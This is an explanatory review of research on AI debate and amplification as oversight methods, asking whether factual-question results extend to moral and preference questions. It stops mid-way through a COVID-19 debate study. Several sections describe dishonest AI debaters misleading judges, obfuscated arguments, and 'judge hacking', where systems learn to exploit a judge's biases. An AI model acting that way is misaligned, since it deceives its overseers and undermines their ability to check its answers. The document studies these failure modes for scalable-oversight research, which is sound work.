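# Do Debate and Amplification Results on Factual Questions Carry Over to Value Judgments?

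## How debate and amplification work, and why value questions are hard to test

Debate and amplification are proposed methods for training AI systems on questions that people cannot answer, or cannot check, without help. Developers commonly train language models by having people compare or rate their answers, then making highly rated answers more likely. This stops working when the rater cannot tell a good answer from a plausible bad one. Both methods are meant to fix this by giving the rater help from AI. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by combining AI answers to its subquestions, and the AI learns from the result.

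Researchers at OpenAI proposed debate and amplification in 2018 to teach AI systems what people want as well as what is true. Nearly all experiments since then have used questions whose answers the experimenters can establish independently of the debate. It is less clear what those experiments imply for value questions, which ask what is good, right or preferable. Informed people may disagree on such questions even when they agree on the facts.

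### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe debate as a game:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may coincide.
3. The two take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, so each system tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

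The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, for example to choose the debater who said "the most useful true thing". The systems learn by playing against copies of themselves, as AI systems have done to learn Go. To save human time, another model can learn to predict the judge's verdicts and decide most of the training games. After training, a user can stop at step 2 and take the opening answer. The hope is that a system trained against a strong critic will open with an answer that would survive criticism.

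The paper's worked example is the question "Where should I go on vacation?" One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose it. Alice then objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, which would change the judge's choice to Alaska. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice can say nothing more that might change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bali wins. The debate continues until a debater gives up, even if the judge feels sure earlier, because the judge may have forgotten something that matters, like the passport, or may not know about it, like the expedited service.

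Most of the relevant considerations never come up, such as Bali's nicer beaches or Alaska's pleasantly warm summers. All the possible points and counterpoints form a large tree, and one debate follows a single path through it. We have reason to trust that path because each debater had an incentive to pick the most damaging reply available. If Alice had a better objection than the passport, she should have used it. This inference is only as good as the debaters, since a weak debater may overlook the objection that would have decided the matter.

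The vacation question is a preference question. A judge can look up how long a passport takes, but not which destination is right. Irving and colleagues assume that the judge can rank any two destinations, and given that ability, two perfectly played statements are enough to find the best one. The judge does the ranking, using relevant facts that the debaters contribute. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) retells the example more plainly. In one branch, a debater complains that Bali is too hot, and the opponent answers that the judge prefers too hot to too cold. That reply is a claim about the judge's own taste, on which the judge is the best authority.

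The 2018 paper also considers a judge with no firm ranking. Alice could then argue that Alaska and Bali are too dissimilar to compare. To defeat this argument, Bob would need to name an advantage of Bali that Alice could not counter with an advantage of Alaska that the judge finds incomparable to it. So even a debate about holidays can end without a winner on the merits, and more facts about passports would not resolve it.

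### Amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a way for a person, H, to train an AI system, X. H receives a question Q, asks X a fixed number of useful subquestions, one at a time, and combines the subanswers into a final answer A. X then trains on the pair (Q, A), so that it learns to give in one step the answer H reached with its help. At first X answers at random, so H has to work out the answers alone. Once X can answer easy questions, H can use its answers to solve slightly harder ones, which X then learns to answer. A second model learns to imitate H's choices, which reduces the human labour.

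Splitting a question into smaller ones and combining the answers is called decomposition. The smallest questions, which the person answers unaided, are called elementary judgments. Suppose the traveller has eight candidate destinations. The person can ask for the best of the first four and the best of the last four, then compare the two winners, and each group of four can be split again. Eight candidates need three layers of comparison, and every doubling of the list adds one more. A debate can cover the same list with two statements, because the second debater only has to name a better place than the first debater did. But every comparison in the amplification tree is still a judgment about which place the traveller would prefer. The person can split "Alaska or Bali?" further, into when the passport could arrive, the January weather and how much the traveller minds heat, but the last is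 still a matter of taste.

People can also decompose the question differently. In an interview on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Irving said that Christiano and another researcher, Andreas Stuhlmueller, leaned towards a first subquestion such as "What would be a good way to decide where to go on vacation?" Irving saw this as a drawback of amplification, because the person has to reason about how to choose before reaching any destination, whereas a debate can open with Bali or Alaska. The difference matters for value questions because a method of choosing may already favour some outcomes. For example, a traveller who decides by cost per day will end up somewhere different from one who decides by novelty.

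Christiano and colleagues say explicitly that values enter when the person, H, combines the subanswers. Their example compares two designs for a public transit system, with subquestions about usefulness, cost and risk. H then has to decide how to weigh benefits to different groups and which risks are acceptable. A lower-level question, how to trade off immediate and distant costs, breaks down into estimating interest rates and evaluating "our intrinsic time preferences". The method has no external measure of a good answer, so the standard is implicit in how H combines the subanswers. Christiano and colleagues hope that the model being trained, X, learns these value judgments while it learns the task. Their experiments could not test this because they used five algorithmic tasks with known answers and a hand-written program in place of H.

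The two methods also differ in who has to notice a missing consideration. Irving's example in the interview is a group of people assessing a job candidate. None of them wants to be racist, but it never occurs to them to ask whether the name on the résumé is influencing them. In amplification, their prejudice can affect the answer through subquestions that each look harmless, while in debate an opponent can win by pointing it out. This advantage of debate depends on the judge disliking being prejudiced. Irving and Askell warn that a judge who is happy to hear a bias confirmed could make the debates even more biased.

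### The central claim and the doubt about moral questions

The case for debate depends on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Whether this is true in any particular setting is, in their view, an empirical question. If it is, they hope that each debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. They support the claim with mathematical results about an idealised judge and with small demonstrations. Amplification, in its basic form, relies on a similar assumption, that lying is harder than asking the question that exposes the lie.

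One demonstration uses a photograph of a cat or a dog that two human debaters can see but the judge cannot. Each debater may reveal a single pixel. Suppose the honest debater marks a small, thin rectangle and claims that its centre is the cat's green eye. The liar, who has to defend "dog", answers that it is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would also leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie has to fit the rest of the picture, and the honest debater can narrow the dispute until one pixel settles it. The honest side usually won in informal games, and Irving and colleagues left formal experiments to later work.

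They then concede that a reader may accept the cat and dog result and still doubt that debate works for complex moral questions. They question whether argument can move judges away from moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. To test this, they suggest choosing a subject on which people tend to be biased when answering alone, and measuring whether two or three steps of debate reduce the bias. Their list of future work includes "human experiments that test value judgement".

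The structure of the game gives a further reason for doubt. The photograph dispute ends at a pixel that the judge can see and neither debater can fake. A moral dispute may end at an elementary judgment such as "keeping this promise matters more than obeying this law", which an opponent can reject without contradicting any fact. It also becomes less clear what counts as a lie. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* that debate experiments have treated lying as defending the answer marked incorrect, whereas lying in the full sense requires the speaker to believe the claim is false. Without an agreed correct answer, only the speaker's belief separates a lie from an honest argument. A debater on a moral question can still misstate facts, and an opponent can still expose that, so the central claim still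 applies to those statements. It is much less obvious what the claim would mean for the rest of the argument.

### Why experiments need a known answer

Irving and Askell set out the practical difficulty. Debate is meant for problems with no other source of truth, because developers who had such a source could train a model on it directly. But without one, nobody can measure whether the debate reached the correct answer. They propose to start in domains where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not, and to count a debate as successful when the winning side is the one arguing for the truth. They list nine criteria for suitable tasks, and four of them have done much to shape later studies:

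- The experimenters know the true answer from a source other than the debate.
- False answers are plausible, so that the honest side does not win simply because the truth is obvious.
- The debaters know more than the judge. Many experiments create this information gap by letting the debaters read material that the judge cannot see.
- The judge can check some facts. If only the debaters saw a coin land, no exchange of arguments will tell the judge whether it was heads.

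Value questions do not fit this list of requirements well. One requirement is a known answer, and Irving and Askell expected reliable answers to be harder to find in experiments on ethical biases, especially where people disagree. Another is that the debaters know something the judge does not. Bob can know something about passports that the judge doesn't, but Carro and colleagues observe that on a moral dilemma the debaters have no more access to a correct answer than the judge has. The debaters may know more arguments, but it is not clear that this is the same advantage.

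The 2019 list includes ethics among the realistic subjects that experimenters should try if possible, but in practice they have mostly chosen questions with verifiable answers. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, wanted questions on which people hold strong prior beliefs, and chose claims about COVID-19. They used a language model to screen the claims against six of the nine criteria, including plausible falsehood and verifiability, and kept 121 after a manual check. The pattern continues in three papers from 2026. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* limits its question to "verifiable domains", *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* examines rhetorical tactics in debates "with known correct answers", and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* measures judges by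 their accuracy. Carro and colleagues chose subjective questions instead, so they could not compute judge accuracy.

### Three kinds of value question

The obstacle is less serious for some value questions than for others, because some disputes rest on a factual premise. Suppose two people agree that a city should require surgical masks on buses if they work much better than cloth ones, and disagree only about whether they do. Evidence could settle their disagreement. One of the claims that Rahman and colleagues discuss is that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less effectively than surgical masks. A mask policy might depend on such a claim, although their judges assessed only whether claims were true and did not assess the policy itself.

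The right answer to a question of personal preference, such as whether to vacation in Alaska or Bali, depends on what one person wants. That person can still choose wrongly, for example by forgetting how much jet lag spoils a trip, but other people's tastes don't affect the answer.

People can agree on all the facts and still disagree about what is right. Carro and colleagues grouped their scenarios by which norms conflict, and in one group "Do not break the law" conflicts with "Do not break a promise". Two people may agree about what someone promised, what the law forbids and who would suffer, but not about what that person should do. Irving and Askell expect some disagreements like this to persist even at reflective equilibrium, when people have adjusted their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together.

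Few real questions are of only one kind, so the distinction works better for the parts of a question than for the whole. Irving and Askell argue that values are entangled with so many facts that model builders cannot cleanly separate them. The transit decision, for example, involves ridership forecasts, local tastes and fairness between neighbourhoods.

For a dispute that rests on a factual premise, "carry over" means that debate helps the judge get the premise right and the judge's verdict then follows from it. Accuracy on factual questions is direct evidence only that debate helps with the premise, since a judge may accept the fact and keep the old verdict. For a personal preference, such as where to go on vacation, carrying over would mean that debate leads people to choices they still endorse once they know the relevant facts, perhaps after they have taken the trip. A debater who talks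 someone into wanting Bali wins the debate but may not meet that standard. Moral conflicts have no such later check, so the claim has to be weaker, for instance that arguments relying on exposed falsehoods or hidden prejudice lose, or that the verdict does not depend on which side spoke last. The claim could also be that debate identifies the questions it cannot settle. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that where people disagree too much to answer reliably, a debater should be able to win by admitting that nobody knows the answer yet.

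## What the mathematical proofs assume about the judge

The mathematical results on debate come from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. The proofs do not depend on the subject of the debate, but they replace the human judge with an idealised one. How well they carry over to value questions therefore depends on how closely a person making a value judgment resembles that idealised judge.

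### The 2018 theorem

Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a fixed procedure, H, which takes the question and the debaters' statements and outputs 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". H must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

Without a debate, H has to answer the question q alone. Now suppose that Alice argues for "yes" and may make one statement, x. She wins if there is any x that makes H accept, so H can now handle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, like a very large sudoku. If Bob may reply with a statement y, Alice wins only if there is an x such that for every y, H accepts. Each further move adds another "there is" or "for every", so a debate of n moves evaluates the formula

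∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = 1

where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". If the formula is true, Alice can win whatever Bob says. If it is false, Bob can win whatever Alice says.

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge H such that perfect play in a debate gives the right answer, if the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question.

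One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2³⁰, which is about a billion. She must also state how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after thirty halvings they are arguing about a single number. H only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime, even though the original claim covered about a billion numbers.

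Amplification has a similar structure because it recursively splits questions into subquestions until only elementary judgments remain. With three subquestions per question and ten levels, there are 59,049 elementary judgments. PSPACE includes recursion over trees of exponential size, as long as the number of levels is polynomial. In a debate about the ten-level tree, the debaters would pick one path, and the judge would make one elementary judgment after ten steps. Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes debate as a modified version of amplification.

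In the theorem, we start with a problem and then choose a judge, H, that suits it. The proof does not show that an actual person is that H. Conversely, any H gives the debaters some problem to solve, namely which questions "yes" can win before that judge. If H mistakenly treated 9 as prime, the prime-counting debate would proceed in the same way, but its total would include 9.

The same argument applies if the debaters disagree about how many of a billion people a policy treats unfairly. Thirty halvings bring them to one person, and H decides whether the policy treats that person unfairly. Two judges with different ideas of fairness will produce different totals, and each total is the correct output of that judge's debate. The theorem therefore applies to value questions as well as to factual ones, but it only concerns what follows from the judge's elementary judgments. It does not imply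 that these judgments match anything independent of the judge. We can check H's judgments about primes against a definition, and in Go, which Irving and colleagues use as an analogy, the rules determine who won. We can check judgments about fairness only against further human judgments.

### When neither side has a winning argument

The formula also depends on who speaks first. Suppose each side makes only one statement, chosen from two. In a table of the judge's verdicts, the rows are the arguments for "yes", the columns are the replies for "no", and 1 means that "yes" wins.

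| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Argument A | 1 | 1 |
| Argument B | 0 | 1 |

In this table, "yes" wins by choosing argument A, whatever the other side says and whoever speaks first. Argument A is a winning row. A different judge might produce this table instead:

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Argument A | 1 | 0 |
| Argument B | 0 | 1 |

Here, if "yes" opens with A, "no" wins with reply 2, and if "yes" opens with B, "no" wins with reply 1. But if "no" has to speak first, "yes" can pick whichever argument beats the reply. So whoever speaks second wins, even though the judge and the available arguments are the same in both orders. In the notation above, ∃x∀y H(x, y) = 1 is false and ∀y∃x H(x, y) = 1 is true. If both sides speak at once, the best either can do is choose at random, and each wins half the time.

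Of the sixteen ways to fill such a table, seven give "yes" a winning row, seven give "no" a winning column, and two give neither side a winning argument. Winning arguments become rarer in larger tables. If we filled a ten-by-ten table by tossing coins, neither side would have one about 98% of the time. Real judges don't toss coins, but the calculation shows that a winning row needs some explanation. The central claim of debate, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, amounts to saying that the honest side has a winning argument.

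On factual questions, the explanation is that every lie has to fit the surrounding facts, like the blade of grass in the cat photograph. It is less clear what would constrain the debaters on a value question. Suppose the question is whether someone should break a minor law to keep a promise. "Yes" can argue that (A) a friend relied on the promise, or that (B) the law serves no purpose in this case. "No" can reply that (1) laws would collapse if everyone judged them for themselves, or that (2) the person should never have made the promise. Reply 1 answers B but does little against A, and reply 2 does the reverse. A judge who accepts the argument for "yes" unless the reply answers it will produce the second table, even though neither debater has lied.

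More turns would let the debaters answer these replies, which helps if the judge eventually reaches a view that no further point would change. If the latest point can always persuade the judge, extra turns only move the advantage to whoever speaks last. The wrong side may also have an opening argument that beats every reply. Irving and colleagues consider a debater who opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, while the rebuttal relies on premises that the debaters accept but the judge does not.

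The two-by-two example suggests a test that does not require a known answer. If researchers run the same debate in both orders and each side loses when it speaks first, neither side has a winning argument before that judge, assuming the debaters play well. When Irving and colleagues had AI agents argue over images of digits, with a trained image classifier as judge, the honest side won 87.4% of six-pixel games when it moved first and 90.4% when it moved second. Speaking order made little difference here, where the truth was fixed and the liar had to commit to one false digit. When Carro and colleagues had AI models debate subjective questions, the second speaker had an advantage.

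### Human judgment as a black box

The 2018 theorem lets the honest debater use unlimited computing power to find a winning reply, which no real AI system can do. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest side with realistic computing power can win, even against an opponent with no such limit. They also model human judgment in a way that suits value questions better. They treat it as an oracle, a black box that answers questions with "yes" or "no", and their proof does not assume that the oracle's answers follow any pattern. A separate procedure, M, gives instructions in ordinary language for when to consult the oracle and how to use its answers.

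The motivating example for doubly-efficient debate is a language model that drafts a legal contract. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so an expert ought to check every passage, but this would take too long. In the debate, one system sets out its reasoning step by step and the other points to a step it disputes. A person then judges only that step. Under the conditions of the proof, the number of human judgments stays constant however long the contract is.

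In this setting, the correct answer is the one M would give if somebody ran it in full and obtained every human judgment it asked for. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that human judgment defines whether a passage of the contract is correct. A value judgment can therefore serve as an oracle answer without changing the mathematics.

The debaters have to predict these answers, because the proof gives them access to the same oracle as the judge. In practice, this access stands for what an AI system has learned about people. A system may know that most people disapprove of cruelty and still be poor at predicting how a particular judge weighs loyalty against honesty. The oracle also responds to an exact text, so two wordings of the same dilemma are separate questions and may get different answers. If people are sensitive to wording, the result depends on who phrases the elementary question.

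People also give different answers to the same question on different occasions, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat each answer as random and independent of the others. Independence makes it possible to reduce the error by asking repeatedly and taking the majority answer. If a judge is right 60% of the time, the majority answer from 101 independent attempts is right about 98% of the time.

Value judgments could meet this assumption if the variation comes from lapses of attention, or if each question goes to a new person chosen at random. But in the second case, the majority only shows which view is more common. If 60% of people would put keeping a promise above obeying the law, a majority of a 101-person panel will do so about 98% of the time, and it would reach that verdict just as often if the 60% were mistaken. If everyone on the panel shares a prejudice, their errors are not independent,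 and adding a hundred more people who share it will not correct the mistake.

### How much the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how few bits a judge must inspect, from the transcript and the original input together, to decide a debate correctly. They call this number the debate query complexity. In one of their methods, cross-examination, Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation of s steps, and Bob points to a step that does not follow. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ s bits, then Alice's result for that step and the two values it depends on, which take one bit each. The total is log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 for a million steps.

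A judge can decide essentially everything that debate can decide efficiently with a number of queries proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input. When the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge needs at least log₂ n queries. Letting the judge choose queries at random barely helps.

Most of the 23 bits only show the judge where to look, so the result doesn't mean that 23 moral judgments can settle a question with a million parts. The proof also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who always responds in the same way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the effect of including human value queries as an open problem. Even if the result extended to them, more would depend on each judgment because there would be fewer of them. The debaters choose which step the judge sees, so if a judge is reliable on most questions but has one weak spot, they may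 mostly choose steps that fall in it.

### Obfuscated arguments and stability

Doubly-efficient debate requires a debater to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. Recursive debate takes less work because the debaters expand only the parts they disagree about, but it also lets a dishonest debater win by splitting an easy question into subclaims that are very hard to check. Both debaters may know that one of a thousand subclaims is false without knowing which, and an honest debater who has to guess will find it one time in a thousand. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it arose in experiments.

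Some ethical arguments have a similar structure. Suppose Alice says that a year of agony for one person is less bad than a year of slightly milder pain for ten people, that this is less bad than still milder pain for a hundred, and so on. After a hundred steps, she concludes that mild headaches for some enormous number of people are worse than the agony. Each step sounds plausible, but many people reject the conclusion. If a mathematical proof reaches a false conclusion from true premises, some step must be wrong. Here, Bob cannot be sure there is an error to find. The judge might accept the conclusion on reflection, or might deny that "worse than" comparisons can be chained in this way.

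*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes who has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each one. Alice must then pick a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither of them can find an error in Bob's numbers, Bob wins. He could give each of the hundred steps about pain a probability of 99%. If the steps are independent, the probability that they all hold is about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰), and Alice would have to show that a particular 99% was too low.

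Bob can also use this tactic against honest arguments, so the proof needs a further condition. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if she has a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not change much when the probabilities of the subclaims change slightly. The first version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, and its main theorem was wrong as a result. The corrected version, dated July 2026, uses the probability of each subclaim taken alone. If Alice has only unstable arguments, she loses even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this limitation is reasonable, because people should be suspicious of arguments that depend on many imprecise judgments being exactly right.

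Some value arguments would meet the stability condition. If a transit plan is cheaper, faster and fairer than its rival, a little doubt about each point doesn't change the conclusion. Long chains like the argument about pain would not meet the condition, and neither would close decisions that balance many considerations, which may include many of the moral questions people find hard. A simple conflict between a promise and a law could meet it, since it has only one or two subclaims, but meeting the condition wouldn't show whether the judge's answer to "does the promise matter more?" was a good one.

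Another limitation of the 2025 result is that it protects an honest estimator only on average over a range of questions, which could affect value questions in particular. If 1% of the questions were moral, a system could answer 99% of all the questions correctly and still get every moral question wrong.

### The October 2026 protocol

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) obtained a guarantee for each individual question. Part of their motivation is that many tasks have "inherently subjective or fuzzy descriptions", so people have to check the results. In their protocol, Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which of them are true. Bob can either dispute a subclaim or win by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors.

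In their example, an AI system has done a social science project and the debaters disagree about a modelling assumption. Everyone accepts that the assumption is justified if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice claims that 66 of them meet this test. If the assumption is unjustified, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and has about a one in four chance of catching her. If she had claimed only 50 papers, being wrong about one could reverse the result, and Bob might have to check them all.

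Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity, ρ, which is about 4 in the first case. Bob's chance of finding a false claim after d levels is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this lower bound is 1 in 64, even though the full tree has 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. Honest play is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in the 2025 protocol Bob's winning strategy depended on Alice's.

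This protocol requires all parties to accept the rule for combining the subclaims before the debate starts, which is more agreement than people usually have on value questions. In the example, the rule is a majority vote, and a person can check that it makes sense. For a transit plan, two people might agree about every cost and benefit but disagree about whether to add them up or to treat harm to the poorest neighbourhood as decisive. They could debate the rule itself, but that debate would need its own rule for combining subclaims.

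Even an agreed rule can mislead if the subclaims are not independent. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 post about using AI systems for safety research, warns that existing methods, including debate, may fail because they lack a good way to aggregate correlated evidence. Moral considerations are probably often correlated. Three objections to a new policy may all come from the same dislike of change, and a majority vote would count that dislike three times.

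Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do substantially better on these problems, so further progress would require assumptions about how human judgment behaves. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) replaces the two debaters with a single prover for computations that consult an oracle. Li and colleagues describe a single-prover method by Chen and co-authors that works if the computation can tolerate a small fraction of corrupted answers, or if the oracle's answers follow a simple algebraic pattern. Some value arguments might tolerate a few corrupted answers, but it is hard to see why moral judgments would follow such a pattern.

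### Systematic errors in the judge

Repetition can remove random errors, and a stable argument can still hold when a few of its subclaims are mistaken. Neither helps much if the judge is consistently wrong about a certain kind of question, because a debater trained to win can learn to steer the debate towards such questions. Irving and Askell suggest that debate improves strong judges, who change their minds when someone points out a bias, and makes weak judges worse. If so, debate would work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it.

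The threshold model is a conjecture. The PSPACE theorem shows that suitable judges exist in principle, and Irving and colleagues take this to indicate that there is some threshold. The theorem does not show where the threshold is or whether people are above it. Irving and Askell call the model "only intuition" and add that the region in between could be very large, or that the threshold could differ from question to question. The last possibility matters most here, because if moral questions have a higher threshold than reading comprehension, a judge's success at reading comprehension is little evidence of how well that judge will do on moral questions.

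Using several judges does not avoid the problem. Irving and Askell cite Condorcet's jury theorem, by which a majority vote improves judgments that are slightly better than chance and worsens those that are slightly worse. If 101 independent judges are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute, tries to build some tolerance for systematic error into the debate. It requires that the full procedure, with every human judgment carried out, give safe answers, and separately that the debate reproduce those answers efficiently. Systematic human error can cause the first requirement to fail even when the second is met. The post replaces the assumption of a reliable judge with the weaker assumption that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction, ε, of questions,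 and that nobody knows which ones.

The protocol lets Bob choose up to a fraction ε of the questions and rewrite the judge's answers to them as he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives any set of errors up to that size. She could succeed by reaching the same conclusion in several independent ways, but she would fail if her argument relied on one doubtful intuition.

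The guarantee depends on which questions we use to define the judge's error rate. A judge may be wrong on 1% of the questions that people normally face, but debaters could learn to concentrate on strange questions within that 1%. We could instead define the error rate over the questions that trained debaters ask, but then we would have to assume that the judge is reliable on those.

A reader of the post asked how anyone could measure ε when there are no correct answers to compare with. One reply was that researchers could put more effort into some questions, for example by giving teams of experts more time, and use the results as a check. This seems promising for hard factual questions, but it is less helpful for moral ones, where experts with plenty of time may still disagree. Another suggestion was to raise ε until the system stops being useful and then lower it a little. This would set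 a working value but would not show that the judge's real error rate is below it.

The same reader worried that a narrow topic might fit entirely inside the ε that Bob can rewrite. This could easily happen with value judgments. If ε is 1% and questions about euthanasia make up 0.1% of the total, Bob can reject every human judgment about euthanasia. Alice then could not win any argument that depends on those judgments, however sound they are.

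Researchers now call it judge hacking when AI systems learn to exploit a judge's biases and prior beliefs. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) analyse it in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they show that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce the risk. They also consider it crucial that judges remain reliable on the worst claims a debater could steer them towards, because a debater who looks for weak spots could exploit even a judge who performs well on average. Later jury experiments with AI judges supported the prediction that a larger jury does not help if its members share a bias.

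The case for a diverse jury is that people with different backgrounds make different mistakes, which a vote can cancel out. On a value question, they may also have different values. Suppose one jury puts the promise above the law by five votes to two, and another jury, drawn from a different community, decides the opposite way by the same margin. On a factual question, we would know that at least one jury was wrong. On this question, both juries may have understood every argument and rejected every falsehood, in which case the choice of jurors determined the verdict.

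## Debate experiments on questions with known answers

The proofs do not show whether real people, or weaker AI models, judge well enough for debate to work. How often judges pick the known answer after a debate is informative only if we know how often they would have picked it without one.

Some studies therefore let judges answer unaided. Others use consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A single adviser, the consultant, argues for one of two answers while the judge asks questions. Half the time, the researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer. If a judge accepts the consultant's answer with the same probability, a, whether or not it is right, the judge's accuracy is

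½a + ½(1 − a) = ½

for any value of a. Trusting judges and suspicious judges both score 50%, and only judges who can tell good advice from bad do better.

Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training by human ratings. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that it also has the structure of everyday use, where one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. But Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, think consultancy is probably a weak baseline because the consultant is wrong half the time, unlike an ordinary assistant.

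On a value question, researchers could not assign consultants the wrong answer half the time, because they would not know which answer was wrong. They could still assign consultants to opposite sides of the same question and measure how often judges agree with whichever consultant they get. This would show how easily a single consultant can sway judges, but not whether the judges were wrong to agree.

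### Stories the judge could not read

Early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts several thousand words long. Alicia Parrish and co-authors ran two of these experiments in 2022, with people as both debaters and judges. One allowed a single turn of argument and the other allowed two. According to Kenton and colleagues, neither significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

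Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. The debaters read a science-fiction story and then argued for two different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story but decided when to end the debate. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotations that software had verified. On average, the judge saw only 3.5% of the story.

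Suppose the question is why a spaceship's captain turned back, and the two answers are a mutiny and a broken engine. Without the debate, the judge cannot tell which is right. If one debater quotes a line in which the captain inspects the engine, and the other cannot find a line about a mutiny, the judge has a good reason to choose the engine.

Judges were right in 84% of the human debates and 74% of the human consultancies. If the two methods were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge in 40% of cases, often by withholding a key passage that an opponent could have quoted in a debate.

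With GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, the researchers found no difference between debate and consultancy. GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. As a consultant, it left judges right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got AI debaters to argue better. For each turn, their strongest debaters wrote 16 candidate arguments and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine.

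| Study and debaters | Judges | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people | People | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | People | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AI systems were. The judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Debaters won more often when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their persuasiveness, which suggests that lying is harder than refuting a lie on these questions.

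Kenton and colleagues then tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with AI models as debaters and judges. They sampled 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, only the debaters could read an article that helped answer the question. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and college-level science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was usually a weaker model.

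In this early work, when debaters could quote an article that the judge could not see, debate made judges more accurate than they were unaided, though less accurate than judges who could read the article. Debate gave judges little or no advantage over answering alone on tasks without a hidden article. Debate beat consultancy on every task, so a study that compared debate only with consultancy would not have shown that its advantage over unaided judges came mostly from the hidden-article tasks.

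Kenton and colleagues also let the AI systems choose which answer to argue for, as an ordinary assistant would. A lone consultant convinced the judge about equally often whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. When an opponent argued the other side, judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones. This is some evidence that an opponent helps judges reject wrong answers that the AI chose itself, not only those that researchers assigned to it.

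### Judges with views about COVID-19

People usually have no opinion about a story they haven't read. Michael and colleagues found that the judge began with a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of their debates, and they warned that debate might work differently when judges already have strong views, or on political and ethical issues.

Rahman and colleagues tested the first of these possibilities with claims about COVID-19. They selected 68 judges from 650 candidates. Half of the judges had mainstream views about the pandemic and half had skeptical ones. Each judge read a claim, said whether they thought it was true and how confident they were, and then took part in three rounds of debate or consultancy before answering again. Judges could question the AI systems, which were versions of GPT-4o with reference sources to cite. The researchers collected 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy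 sessions.

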